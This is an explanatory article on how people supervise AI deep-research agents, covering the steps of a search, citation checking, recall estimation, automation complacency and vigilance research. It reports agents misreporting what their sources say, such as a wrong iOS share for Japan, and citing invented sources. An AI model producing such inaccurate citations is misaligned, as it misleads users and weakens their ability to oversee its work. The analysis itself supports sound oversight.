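# Human oversight of AI-conducted searches

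## What AI search does and where a person can check it

AI search is any system that searches for sources, selects some of them and writes an answer from them. The simplest example is the short summary that many search pages now show above the links. Deep research agents are at the other end of the range. They are programs built on large language models that run many searches on their own over minutes or hours and return a report with citations. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity all offer one. Human oversight of an AI search means that a person supervises it and can influence how it runs or what happens to the result. How much that person can do depends on which decisions the system makes and which of those it shows.

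### The steps of a search

*Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI's launch page for its ChatGPT agent, includes a sample request. A user asks for iOS and Android adoption rates over ten years in the ten largest developed and ten largest developing economies. The user also wants the share of people who would like to learn another language, the change in mobile penetration, and advice on where to sell a translation app. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI tools for research, reports that commercial agents increasingly converge on one loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing, so they would handle this request in broadly similar ways.

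Before searching, the agent breaks the request into smaller tasks and puts them in order. This planning can also settle what the request's terms mean, often without the user noticing. In *The Deep Research problem*, the technology analyst Evans reviews OpenAI's sample report and points out that "adoption" could mean phones sold, phones in use, share of use or share of spending on apps. The choice changes every number in the report's table. Users can normally see the plan. ChatGPT shows a proposed plan that the user may edit, according to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, and Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* describes an "Edit plan" button for the same purpose. In the version for software developers, the developer has to switch on plan review, according to Google's *Gemini Deep Research Agent*.

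The agent then writes search queries for each task. *Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these systems, describes the queries for each sub-goal as a function of the plan, the sub-goal itself and the evidence gathered so far. The pages an agent happens to read early on therefore shape what it looks for later. Users see little of the queries. The activity logs that OpenAI printed beside other sample questions consist of a short heading, a sentence or two of commentary and the label "[search action]". The commentary only occasionally includes the words of the query.

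A search engine answers the query with a ranked list of pages. Zhang and colleagues report that in 2025 OpenAI's agent used Microsoft's Bing, Google's used Google's own search, and Perplexity combined a web index with its own ranking. An agent cannot reach a page outside the index unless another page links to it. The printed logs do not include the lists of results, so a user reading them could not tell which pages the engine had returned.

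The agent uses titles and snippets to choose which pages to open, then chooses which passages to use within each page. *OpenResearcher* (2026), an open project that generates training examples for such agents, has separate actions for these steps: "search" returns snippets, "open" loads a full page and "find" locates an exact string in it. The agent may therefore never open a source that appears in the results, or may open it and pass over the relevant paragraph. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that early versions of its agent consistently chose content farms, sites written to rank well in search engines, over academic PDFs and personal blogs that ranked lower. Human testers noticed this, and instructions about source quality helped resolve it. An ordinary user may see the names of the sites the agent visited, but usually not those it passed over.

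After each round of reading, the agent either searches again or stops. In Anthropic's system, a lead agent makes this decision for several subagents that search in parallel. The company's guideline is to use two to four subagents for a direct comparison, with 10 to 15 tool calls each (a tool call is one search, page visit or similar action), and more than ten subagents for complex research. The smartphone question would presumably count as complex because it covers twenty countries and several measures.

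The agent selects again when it writes the report, because it has to reconcile conflicting figures and leave out most of what it read. The user sees the whole finished table but usually none of the rejected figures. Citations may be added last. In Anthropic's design, a separate agent receives the documents and the report after the research loop ends and works out where the citations belong. A citation added this way points to a source that might support the sentence, which may not be the source the agent used to write it.

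With a list of links, the user chooses which pages to read and extracts the information herself. Weiss (2026), in *AI Deep Research and Why the Old School Has Closed*, an article for librarians, sums up this older routine as "Search, Click, Read, Extract, Report" and the newer one as "Prompt/Ask, Verify, Synthesize". In the older routine, the search engine ranked the pages, which had its own effects, but the user could see the titles she did not click on. She also saw each figure on the page where its publisher had put it, with any explanation the publisher gave. With a deep research agent, she makes no choices between the plan and the report unless she steps in.

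### Before, during and after the search

A person can step in at three moments. Before the search, she can give instructions and correct the plan. For the smartphone question, she could specify that adoption means phones in use. OpenAI also lets users restrict the search to particular websites or just give those sites more weight, and Weiss recommends prompts that ask for official statistics and regulators' reports first. Giving such instructions takes little effort and affects every later step. But the user has to know in advance which sources are good, and if she restricts the search to a list, the agent will miss whatever lies outside it.

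While the search runs, a person can watch, redirect or stop it. OpenAI added live progress and the option to interrupt in February 2026, according to an update to *Introducing deep research*, and Google has a panel that summarizes what the model has found and what it will do next. Such displays may not give a person enough to act on. For *InterDeepResearch*, Pan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight frequent users of deep research systems and had them think aloud as a search ran. One user of OpenAI's agent could see that it was searching and then reading, but said, "I don't know what specific content it's searching for or reading". Several could not make out the overall state of the research. Another complained of having no way to correct an agent that was drifting off course. OpenAI's update makes this possible in ChatGPT, but an interrupt button is of little use to someone who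 cannot tell that anything has gone wrong. The sample was small, and the interviews show what frustrates users but not how often they would have intervened well. The companies do not expect users to watch the search. OpenAI told users at launch that a search would take 5 to 30 minutes and that they could step away until a notification arrived. Google says a search usually takes 5 to 10 minutes and that users can leave the chat.

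The user's last chance to check the search comes after it ends, when she has the report, its citations, a list of sources and, in ChatGPT, a history of the agent's activity. She can use the citations to test what the report says, but reconstructing the search is harder, even for the people who built the agent. When users told Anthropic that its agents were "not finding obvious information", the company's engineers could not tell whether the agents were writing bad queries, choosing poor sources or using broken tools. They could diagnose the failures only after they added full tracing of the agents' steps.

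### Four kinds of fault

Evans traced one cell of OpenAI's sample table, the figure for Japan. The table showed 69% of Japanese smartphones on iOS and 31% on Android, and listed Statcounter and Statista as its sources. That cell has three of the four faults that matter for oversight.

The agent had misreported real sources. Statcounter had not shown 69% for more than a year. Evans got past several obstacles on Statista's site and found figures from the research firm Kantar Worldpanel that were close to the reverse, with 36% iOS and 63% Android. This is a silent error, meaning that it leaves no visible sign. A reader can discover it by opening the link and looking for the number, but not by merely confirming that the link works.

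The agent had also chosen weak sources over a better one. Statcounter measures web traffic, which overstates the iPhone's share of phones in use because people use expensive phones more than cheap ones. Statista collects other organizations' data, so Evans objects that naming it as the source is like naming a Google search. The link shows readers what the source is, but it helps only those who already know why traffic is a poor measure of ownership.

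The better source was a survey by a Japanese regulator, which put the split at about 53% Android and 47% iOS. The agent's table did not use it, so it is a missed source, meaning a relevant source that the search did not find or did not use. A reader cannot discover a missed source by following the report's links. Evans could name the survey because he knows the smartphone business. A conscientious reader without his knowledge could have opened both links and corrected the table to Kantar's 36%. Her figure would have matched its citation but still been eleven points below the regulator's 47%.

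The last fault is an invented source. Evans did not find one in his check, but the table might, for example, have cited a white paper on handset ownership that no ministry ever published. Weiss warns of wholly manufactured citations and advises readers to suspect any that they cannot quickly verify. This fault is the easiest to catch, because the link fails or opens something unrelated, and a search for the title finds nothing. OpenAI's sample dates from early 2025 and agents have changed a good deal since, so it is weak evidence of how often any of these faults occur in current systems, though readers can still learn as much about each fault from a link as they could then.

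Missed sources can distort a report even when every citation is sound. Recall is the share of all relevant sources that a search finds, and low recall does the most harm when the missing sources lean one way. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily this happens, using 200 questions from a benchmark of systematic reviews. Each question had a fixed pool of studies (3,169 in all), and the direction of each study's evidence was scored from −1 to 1. Two language models then searched each pool for four rounds. When only the order of the studies changed, with either the supporting or the opposing ones first, the average score of the studies the models read shifted by about 0.24. A report that faithfully summarized either selection would pass any check of its citations. The models were fairly small and the searches were short, so an agent that reads more of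 the pool may be less sensitive to order. The experiment also measured the direction of the studies read, not the conclusions of finished reports. The result still supports the paper's claim that nobody can tell from the report alone whether a one-sided selection came from the ranking, the agent's choices or an early stop.

### Terms for failures of checking

Research on automation, much of it older than AI search, describes several ways human oversight fails. Automation complacency is monitoring a usually reliable machine less closely than the task requires, as when a user who has found ten reports sound only skims the eleventh. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point out that automation bias becomes likely precisely when a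 system performs well, because it is then rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. If nothing bad happens for a while, the habit may become what psychologists call learned carelessness.

The concept of automation bias does not quite fit AI search. A pilot who stops looking for information because an instrument has given no alert has neglected part of the job, whereas the purpose of a deep research agent is to do the searching for the user. The user's fault must therefore be failing to evaluate what the agent finds, or failing to search again when the stakes call for it.

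Two kinds of error can follow. A user makes a commission error when she accepts wrong machine advice despite available contrary evidence, for example by copying 69% into her slides when the regulator's survey on her desk gives a different figure. She makes an omission error when she fails to act on a problem because the machine did not flag it. Missed sources make omission errors more likely, since a report will rarely warn about a document that the agent never opened. Whatever the mental process behind it, accepting a wrong figure is overreliance and rejecting a correct one is underreliance, because both terms describe the outcome.

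### When oversight is meaningful

Underreliance matters because checking can introduce errors. Oversight is meaningful when human involvement corrects faulty searches more often than it spoils sound ones. If ten of a hundred reports are faulty, a checker who repairs four of them but introduces mistakes into six sound ones leaves twelve faulty reports.

Sterz and colleagues, who treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as synonyms, take its main purpose to be reducing risk. They hold that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. One is causal power, the power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a program that ranks university applicants it might be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking. AI search resembles the ranking program because a user who distrusts a report can choose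 not to use it. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to give influence, such as pressing a broken stop button or taking actions that the workplace ignores by default. An analyst has only a pseudo-option if her firm will send out the agent's report whatever she finds in it.

Epistemic access is sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of the decision situation, including what the system is doing and what an intervention would achieve. In AI search this seems the hardest condition to meet, because a user may have all the controls she wants but no way to know that a better survey exists. On this account, moral responsibility consists of causal power, epistemic access and self-control, so a user who could not have known about the missing survey was not responsible for its absence. People seem to view their own responsibility in a similar way. In *Don't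 blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight in which a drone crashes, people who had no real choice saw themselves as knowing less and contributing less to the crash than people with a real choice did. This is evidence about how overseers feel, not how well they perform.

Self-control means that the overseer can decide on a course of action and carry it out, which includes staying focused on the task. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a job monitoring autonomous vehicles in which so little happens that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the four conditions to the design of oversight jobs, therefore stresses autonomy and a stimulating task. Watching an AI search that displays "[browse action]" for half an hour may not be stimulating.

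All of these conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words like "sufficient" vague because the amount needed varies by setting. This vagueness makes it hard to establish that a particular user had sufficient access except by seeing whether she caught the faults. That is a reason to count corrections and spoiled reports as well as asking whether the conditions hold.

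The remaining condition, fitting intentions, requires that the overseer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard to other interests. Sterz and colleagues see a danger when one person both uses a system to make decisions and oversees it, as when a hiring manager who wants the best candidates must also watch for unfairness. In AI search, one person usually has both roles, because the person who ought to check the report is the one who ordered it to save time, and every source she opens uses up some of that time.

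## Theoretical reasons why a fast search is hard to supervise

The time an overseer needs depends first on how fast she reads. Even if she read much faster, other limits would remain, because checks miss things, use resources and sometimes do damage. Simple arithmetic shows how large each limit can be.

### Reading speed

The share of an agent's reading that a person can cover while the search runs is

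share covered = (reading rate × length of search) ÷ (number of pages × words per page)

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute. Suppose an agent reads 60 pages of 2,000 words each in 10 minutes. A person reading at the average speed would need about 8.4 hours to read the same 120,000 words. In 10 minutes, they would read 2,380 words, or about 2% of the total.

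The 10 minutes match the upper end of what Google tells its users to expect. The 60 pages are a plausible assumption. Anthropic's guideline for a direct comparison works out at 20 to 60 tool calls in total, some of which will be searches rather than page visits, and complex research gets more. Even a faster reader, at 300 words per minute, would need 6.7 hours to read the pages.

The formula is based on reading every word, which isn't necessary for every kind of supervision. Someone who wants to confirm one figure can search the page for it in seconds. But judging whether the agent was right to skip a paragraph requires reading that paragraph, so the full 8.4 hours is a fair estimate for someone who wants to check the agent's selection as well as its quotations. Even the finished report may take longer to read than it took to produce, since 5,000 words take 21 minutes at the average rate.

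Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make the same point about agents in general, whose intermediate steps appear faster than users can meaningfully review them. Most checking therefore has to happen at another time. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that the labor of verification "does not vanish" when supervision is reduced. Someone still has to decide beforehand what the agent may do, and someone has to validate the result afterwards. By then the user has a short summary of many steps, which can hide where the decisive one occurred. In a search, that step might be an early decision to measure smartphone adoption by web traffic.

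Having a second AI system do the reading instead may not solve the problem, according to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026). The paper argues that agents' work can grow without limit as computing power grows but human oversight cannot, so the share of work people can verify tends to zero. AI checkers make the work look verified, but a checker that shares the agent's weaknesses will miss the errors the agent is most likely to make. Suppose an agent gets 10 answers in 100 wrong and a checker catches 80% of errors. If the checker's misses are unrelated to the agent's, two wrong answers remain. If the checker cannot detect half of the agent's errors and catches 80% of the rest, six remain.

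### Spot checks

The conclusion that the verifiable share tends to zero matters less if a small sample can represent the whole. If 59 citations drawn at random from a very large collection are all sound, there is 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the collection are unsound. This is almost equally true for ten thousand citations and ten million. A company could therefore supervise the general quality of its agents' citations with a small staff.

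The user of a single report is in a worse position, because she needs to know about the citations in front of her. If a report has N citations, of which K are unsound, and she checks n of them at random, then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − C(N − K, n) ÷ C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Take an illustrative report with 40 citations, four of them unsound. The chance that the first citation she checks is sound is 36/40, the chance that the next one is also sound is 35/39, and so on. Multiplying five such fractions gives 57%, so five checks find at least one unsound citation only 43% of the time. She needs 17 checks to reach 90%.

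| Unsound citations among 40 | Chance that 5 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 36 |
| 2 | 24% | 27 |
| 4 | 43% | 17 |
| 8 | 69% | 10 |

Spot checks work best on reports with many faults. As agents improve and reports contain fewer faults, a user has to check more citations to find one. A clean result from a small sample is also weak evidence that a report is sound. If a user checks five of a report's 40 citations and finds all five sound, the user can rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, only that 18 or more of the 40 are unsound.

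On average, seventeen random checks uncover only 1.7 of the four unsound citations, so finding one is useful mainly as a warning that the rest of the report needs attention. The formula also holds only if the user recognizes every unsound citation she opens. She may miss one when the page discusses the right topic but does not support the sentence. If she recognizes only half of them, her chance of finding at least one in five checks falls from 43% to 23%.

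A user who knows where faults are likely can find them much more reliably than by checking citations at random. If all four unsound citations are among the ten that support statistics, and she checks five of those ten, she has a 98% chance of finding at least one. *When Agents Act Unwatched* similarly recommends, for agents generally, concentrating human attention where uncertainty is high or a change would be hard to reverse. However, the user learns little from a targeted sample about the citations outside the target. No sample of citations, random or targeted, includes the sources that the agent failed to cite.

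### The cost of checking

Someone who could check more may reasonably decide not to. A check pays when

probability of an error × loss from the error × chance of catching it > cost of the check

Suppose that 10% of an agent's reports contain a serious error, that each error costs the user $200 if she misses it, and that a check takes $8 worth of her time and catches half of the errors. Checking a report saves her $10 on average, so she should do it. If the agent improves and only 6% of its reports contain a serious error, a check saves her $6 on average, and she should stop checking.

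With the better agent, she misses six errors per 100 reports, up from five with the worse one. She is still better off, because her losses and checking time together cost $1,200, down from $1,800. Anyone who relies on her reports but doesn't share in the time saved is slightly worse off.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) develops this idea into a full model. A worker chooses how likely she is to hand a task to an AI system and how much effort to spend verifying the output. More effort detects more errors, but with diminishing returns. The paper's "verification surplus" has the same structure as the inequality: the system's error probability, times the worker's expected gain from redoing a faulty task, times the chance of detecting the fault, minus the cost of looking for it. Although no one in the model is lazy or biased, very small differences in the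 ability to verify can lead workers to behave in sharply different ways, and a better AI system can make some workers less valuable to their employers because they delegate too much.

The trouble arises because the worker has less at stake than the institution. If an undetected error costs the analyst $200 but costs her firm $2,000, she stops checking once the error rate falls below 8%, while the firm would want her to continue until it falls below 0.8%. The firm cannot easily tell whether she checked a report, since checked and unchecked reports usually look alike.

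These calculations assume that the user knows the error rate, but she may have only a vague impression of it. They also treat a check that finds no error as worthless. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models when users should confirm the steps of an agent's task, notes that as agents improve, checks become less valuable for catching errors and more valuable for keeping trust at the right level. A user who never checks will not notice if the error rate climbs from 6% back to 10%. Some checks are therefore worth doing even though she would skip them if she applied the inequality to each report separately.

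### The dispute over complacency

If it can be sensible to check less as a machine improves, calling people who do so complacent may be unfair. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who study how people supervise machines, raised this objection in 2000. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they wrote that to call behavior complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the design of the system may be at fault. An operator with several instruments cannot watch them all constantly. In Moray's view, showing that she was complacent means working out how often she should have looked at each instrument and showing that she looked less often. A missed signal is not enough evidence, because even good sampling misses some. If four of 40 citations are unsound, a reader who checks 17 at random will miss all four about one time in ten.

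On the opposing view, complacency is a real weakness in how people monitor machines. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, finds that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. But a sensible person would also pay less attention to a task that the machine usually handles well, so those who hold this view still have to show that people pay it less attention than they should.

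*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to supply the missing standard by calculating the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. It then compared this ideal with data from an earlier experiment. People who worked with constantly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the ideal, but they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made them worse. The model's best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, which conflicts with the inequality above, where reliability matters a great deal. What counts as optimal evidently depends on which losses the modeler includes, so a charge of complacency needs a sound model to support it.

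Part of the dispute is about beliefs. A user may check the right amount for the error rate she assumes and still be badly wrong about that rate. In May 2015, for example, British track workers near Doncaster had a near miss with a train while walking back from a job on a line that was still open. They had walked back the same way earlier that day without trouble and assumed they could do so again after lunch. The whole team later agreed that complacency had played a part. One could also say that they drew far too strong a conclusion from a single safe walk. Gemma Innes-Jones, whose work Aerossurance discusses, proposes replacing the word "complacency" with an account of how people perceive risk and how much of it they tolerate.

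The companies that sell agents influence these beliefs too. *When Should Users Check?* warns that optimistic messages based on benchmark scores can lead users to trust an agent too much and stop verifying its work. Moray and Inagaki's objection is therefore strong as a point about blame, but it is less reassuring to anyone who relies on the result, because a missed error does the same harm however sensible the user was. Telling people to be more careful will not do much if they are already making a reasonable trade-off, so it would be better to make checks easier or more likely to catch errors.

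### Overruling a system that is usually right

The inequality for the cost of checking leaves out the damage that a check can do. So does the model by Huang and colleagues, in which a worker may miss an error but never rejects a sound answer. When the system is right with probability a, and a reviewer corrects a share c of its errors but overturns a share o of its sound answers,

accuracy after review = a + (1 − a) × c − a × o

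Suppose a system gives 2,000 answers and gets 95% of them right. A reviewer corrects 30 of the 100 wrong answers (30%) and wrongly overturns 57 of the 1,900 right ones (3%). Accuracy falls from 95% to 93.65%, even though she is ten times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one.

To improve on a system this accurate, she would have to be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, because there are 19 right answers for every wrong one. The same reviewer would raise the accuracy of a weaker system from 80% to 83.6%, but her review stops helping once the system reaches about 91%. An organization could therefore introduce human review when it helps and keep it long after the system has become so accurate that review does harm.

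The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they often are not. Review would still be worthwhile here if leaving an error did more than 1.9 times as much harm as making a correct answer wrong. The formula also assumes that the reviewer must either accept an answer or replace it. In practice she can mark it as doubtful or order another search, so an unfounded suspicion does much less harm.

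The philosopher John Hardwig defended deference to others on more general grounds in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He argued that a person can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence herself, if she has good reason to believe that someone else has it. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors. None of them could have done the whole experiment alone, so each relied on work she could not fully check. Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes more rational to defer to people who are better placed to know than to think for oneself. In the example above, the reviewer who trusts her own judgment is right less often than if she had accepted every answer.

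Hardwig's argument requires the person who defers to have good reasons to think that the other party is in a position to know. For a physicist, these might include her training, her record and colleagues who are motivated to find her errors. It is debatable whether a search agent has reasons for its answers in Hardwig's sense, so the case for relying on it has to rest mainly on measured reliability.

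Average accuracy is not enough to decide which answers to review. Suppose that 90% of questions are easy and the system gets 98% of them right, but it gets only 68% of the hard ones right. Overall accuracy is again 95%. If the reviewer's rates are the same for both kinds of question, her review lowers accuracy on the easy ones but raises it to about 76% on the hard ones. She would do best to review only the hard questions, which would raise overall accuracy to nearly 96%. But people may check the hard answers less. Huang and colleagues cite research in which workers relied more on AI advice for harder tasks, even where the AI was less accurate. The user therefore needs accuracy figures that apply to her kind of question and cover missed sources, preferably from someone other than the seller.

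Her own experience is a poor substitute. After 20 sound reports in a row, the error rate could still be almost 14%, at 95% confidence, and it would take 59 to bring that limit below 5%. Only reports she checked thoroughly count toward this total, because one that she accepted and that never caused trouble may have been wrong in a way nobody noticed. Deferring more often therefore gives her less evidence about whether she should defer.

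### Missed sources

Recall is especially hard to judge, because a report shows how many relevant sources the agent found but not how many exist. A list of 40 good sources could be nearly complete or a small fraction of the literature.

Ecologists face the same problem when they want to know how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them and release them, then make a second catch and count how many of those fish already have marks. If half of them do, the first catch probably contained about half of the fish in the lake. This method is known as capture-recapture, and it works for sources too. If one search finds n₁ relevant sources, an independent search finds n₂, and m appear in both, then

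estimated number of relevant sources = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Suppose an agent finds 40 relevant sources and a librarian working independently finds 20, of which 12 are also on the agent's list. The estimated total is 40 × 20 ÷ 12, or about 67 relevant sources, so the agent's recall is about 60%. The librarian's list gives the same percentage directly, since the agent found 12 of her 20 sources. Together the two searches found 48 different sources, so both missed about 19.

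The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If the librarian's 20 sources are like a random sample of everything relevant, a 95% interval for the agent's recall runs from about 39% to 78%. The method also needs a stable pool of sources, agreement about which ones are relevant, and a second search whose chance of finding a source does not depend on whether the first search found it.

That last requirement is difficult to meet on the web. Two searches that use the same index can find only what the index contains, and pages that rank high for one query tend to rank high for similar ones. Both effects increase the overlap, so the estimate of the pool is too low and the estimate of recall is too high. Suppose that 100 relevant sources exist but the index holds only 67 of them. Two searches of that index could produce the same counts as in the example. The estimate would still be 67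 sources and 60% recall, although the agent had found only 40 of the 100. Running the same agent twice, or asking a second agent that uses the same search engine, is therefore a weak test, because a large overlap may show only that both searches miss the same sources.

A better second search would start somewhere else, such as a specialist's own files, the reference lists of known papers or a regulator's website. But if the librarian deliberately looks where the agent did not, the overlap shrinks and the estimate understates the agent's recall. This is safer for the user than overstating it, and she gains some new sources. The estimate also ignores how much each source matters. The 27 that the agent missed might all repeat what it had already found, or they might include one that would have changed the answer, like the Japanese regulator's survey.

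An independent search also takes time and requires someone who still knows how to search. Deep research agents save people that time but may gradually erode their ability to search.

### Bainbridge's ironies and the loss of situation awareness

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this difficulty, mainly in chemical plants and other process industries. Bainbridge observed that designers often see the human operator as unreliable and try to remove her from the system, but leave her the tasks they do not know how to automate, which are usually the hard ones. The operator must monitor the machine and take over if it fails.

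One irony is that the operator must make sure the automatic controller is working properly, even though the plant uses it because it does the job better than she does. A computer can make decisions faster and using more factors than she can, so she cannot check in real time whether it is following its rules. She can only judge whether its decisions seem "acceptable". If the designers chose a computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear why her judgment should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

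She also cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not sustain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. People become worse at detecting rare signals over time, an effect called the vigilance decrement. It is probably a minor problem for a single AI search, which often ends within half an hour, but a bigger one for someone who reviews agents' reports all day. Bainbridge noted that making people keep a log does not solve it, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A form on which a reviewer ticks "sources checked" could fail in the same way.

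The operator of a chemical plant may have only minutes or seconds to respond before damage occurs, while an AI search report can usually wait. The user can spend 8.4 hours on the sources if the matter is important enough, so checks that were impossible in the control room are often possible here, though slow. But when a plant is out of control, this eventually becomes obvious. Bainbridge thought that automatic systems "should fail obviously", and she worried about controllers that compensate for a developing fault and so hide it until it is too late. A fluent report with a working link to the wrong figure hides its error just as well, and the error may never be noticed.

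Another irony is that supervising an automated process requires skills that operators lose when they stop doing the work themselves. They also acquire useful knowledge of a process only by working with it and seeing the results. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Evans could correct OpenAI's figure for Japan because he knew the smartphone business. A young analyst who has always received finished tables might not learn that web traffic is a poor measure of ownership. Mitchell and colleagues make the same argument about AI agents, that long use weakens the abilities oversight requires. Much of the evidence in their position paper is early or comes from other kinds of work, so how quickly people lose the ability to judge sources remains uncertain.

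*The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticizes specialists in the design of human work for tending to treat variation in how people perform as a liability, although few of their solutions would work without it. This habit of thought is behind many attempts to solve the problems described here. In a search, for example, a person who follows an odd hunch or remembers an obscure survey is inconsistent, but that inconsistency makes her less likely than a second agent to miss the same sources as the first agent.

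Even a skilled person may be unable to step in if she has not followed the work. Bainbridge reported that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Researchers call this understanding "situation awareness". In the engineer Mica Endsley's widely used definition, it consists of perceiving what is happening, comprehending what it means and anticipating what will happen next. Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how automation affects it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions with different amounts of help from an expert system, which then failed. Those who had relied on fuller automation took longer to decide on their own. They had perceived the basic information about as well as the others but understood less of what it meant.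 Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working on a problem to passively receiving information about it.

If the result carries over to AI search, displaying more of the agent's activity will not be enough. A user might see the name of every site the agent visits and still not know which sources disagree, or why the agent preferred one to another. Someone who does her own search learns these things along the way. However, the experiment involved a navigation task and a sudden failure, whereas a user who receives a doubtful report has time to rebuild her understanding if she realizes she needs to.

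One proposed remedy is to automate less. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) discusses intermediate levels of automation, at which a person keeps some of the work and so stays involved. Bainbridge similarly suggested that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, it should work by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. A research agent built this way might stop after each round of results and let the user choose which pages to open. She would then know which pages she had rejected, but she would have to stay at her desk while the search ran.

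## Laboratory and clinical experiments on monitoring automation

A user who monitors an agent's search still has to notice when it goes wrong. Since the Second World War, psychologists have measured how well people monitor machines, at first with clocks and flight simulations and more recently with doctors who use AI. None of these experiments involved a web search, but they show how many of a machine's errors people catch and how many of its correct results people wrongly change. Anyone calculating the effect of oversight would otherwise have to assume these rates.

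### Watching for rare signals

In 1943, the British Air Force commissioned Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of the field. In the test he published in 1948, people watched a clock hand that moved in regular steps and had to report its rare double jumps. The sessions lasted more than two hours, as *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes, and people detected fewer jumps as time went on. This decline is called the vigilance decrement, and it worried Bainbridge.

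Researchers still use versions of the test. *The neuroelectrophysiological and behavioral effects of transcranial direct current stimulation* describes one in which a dot moves one step around a circle every two seconds for about 33 minutes. The dot makes a double jump 32 times in nearly a thousand steps, or roughly once a minute, and the participant has one second to press a button. People become slower as well as less accurate. *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the research, cites an early experiment in which responses slowed over 40 to 50 minutes and improved after an interruption. A firm that employs people to review agents' reports all day might therefore get better work from them by scheduling breaks.

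A falling detection rate has two possible causes, however. The watcher may have become worse at telling signals from everything else, or she may want stronger evidence before she reports one. *Beyond detection rate* argues that much of the research measures only detections and so cannot separate the two. Suppose a watcher at first reports 84% of the signals and raises a false alarm on 16% of the other occasions. Later she reports 50% of the signals and raises false alarms on about 2% of the other occasions. In the standard model of signal detection, which assumes that random noise follows a bell curve, her ability is the same both times, and she has only become more reluctant to report a signal. A rest might help if her ability had declined, while a change in instructions or rewards might be enough if she had become too cautious.

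People also miss rare signals in short tasks. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching for a target in cluttered images missed it much more often when it rarely appeared. In 2007, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that most of this effect disappeared when people could correct their last answer, so many of the misses may have been hasty key presses. In a harder task that imitated airport baggage screening, people still missed some kinds of rare target even when they could correct themselves, so the size of the effect depends on the task.

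Some of the drop in detection when faults are rare would occur even in an ideal observer. Suppose an observer with the same ability as before wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting missed faults and false alarms equally. If half of the items she inspects are faulty, she will catch 84% of the faults under the best policy. If only one item in ten is faulty, she should demand stronger evidence, and she will then catch only 46% of the faults. Her mistakes fall to 7% of all items, compared with 16% if she kept the old policy. The lower detection rate makes spot checks of a good agent even less productive, because a user may be less likely to recognize a faulty citation when such citations are rare.

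*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* considers hospitals that use AI to sort mammograms by risk. A radiologist who reads the high-risk group sees more cancers than usual, which may change how much evidence she needs to flag a mammogram as suspicious, without her noticing.

### Reliable machines and divided attention

The earliest direct evidence on complacency comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), in which 40 people flew a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the aircraft for malfunctions, and they had to step in whenever it missed one. The share of malfunctions the system detected was constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between high and low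 every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those using automation whose reliability varied. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently regardless of the machine's reliability, so the difficulty evidently came from having to fly the plane at the same time. The constant group included people whose system was always poor, so a machine's consistency seems to matter as well as its quality. Someone who starts a deep research agent and goes back to her e-mail has also divided her attention, and if the agent's reports are all of similar quality, nothing prompts her to look more closely.

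The psychologist Linda Skitka tested whether people with an automated aid miss things they would have noticed without one. She describes the experiment in *Automation*, a NASA document, and also published it with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. In a simulated flight, 80 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button at points on a map and responded whenever a gauge entered a red zone. There were 100 such events in a little over an hour. Half of the students had a computerized aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and recommended the wrong response to six others. Skitka told these students that the aid was imperfect but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

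Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), which were omission errors. Students without it missed an average of 0.18 (3%), so almost everybody could detect these events. The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong recommendations (65%), although an accurate gauge or map on the same screen contradicted each one. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

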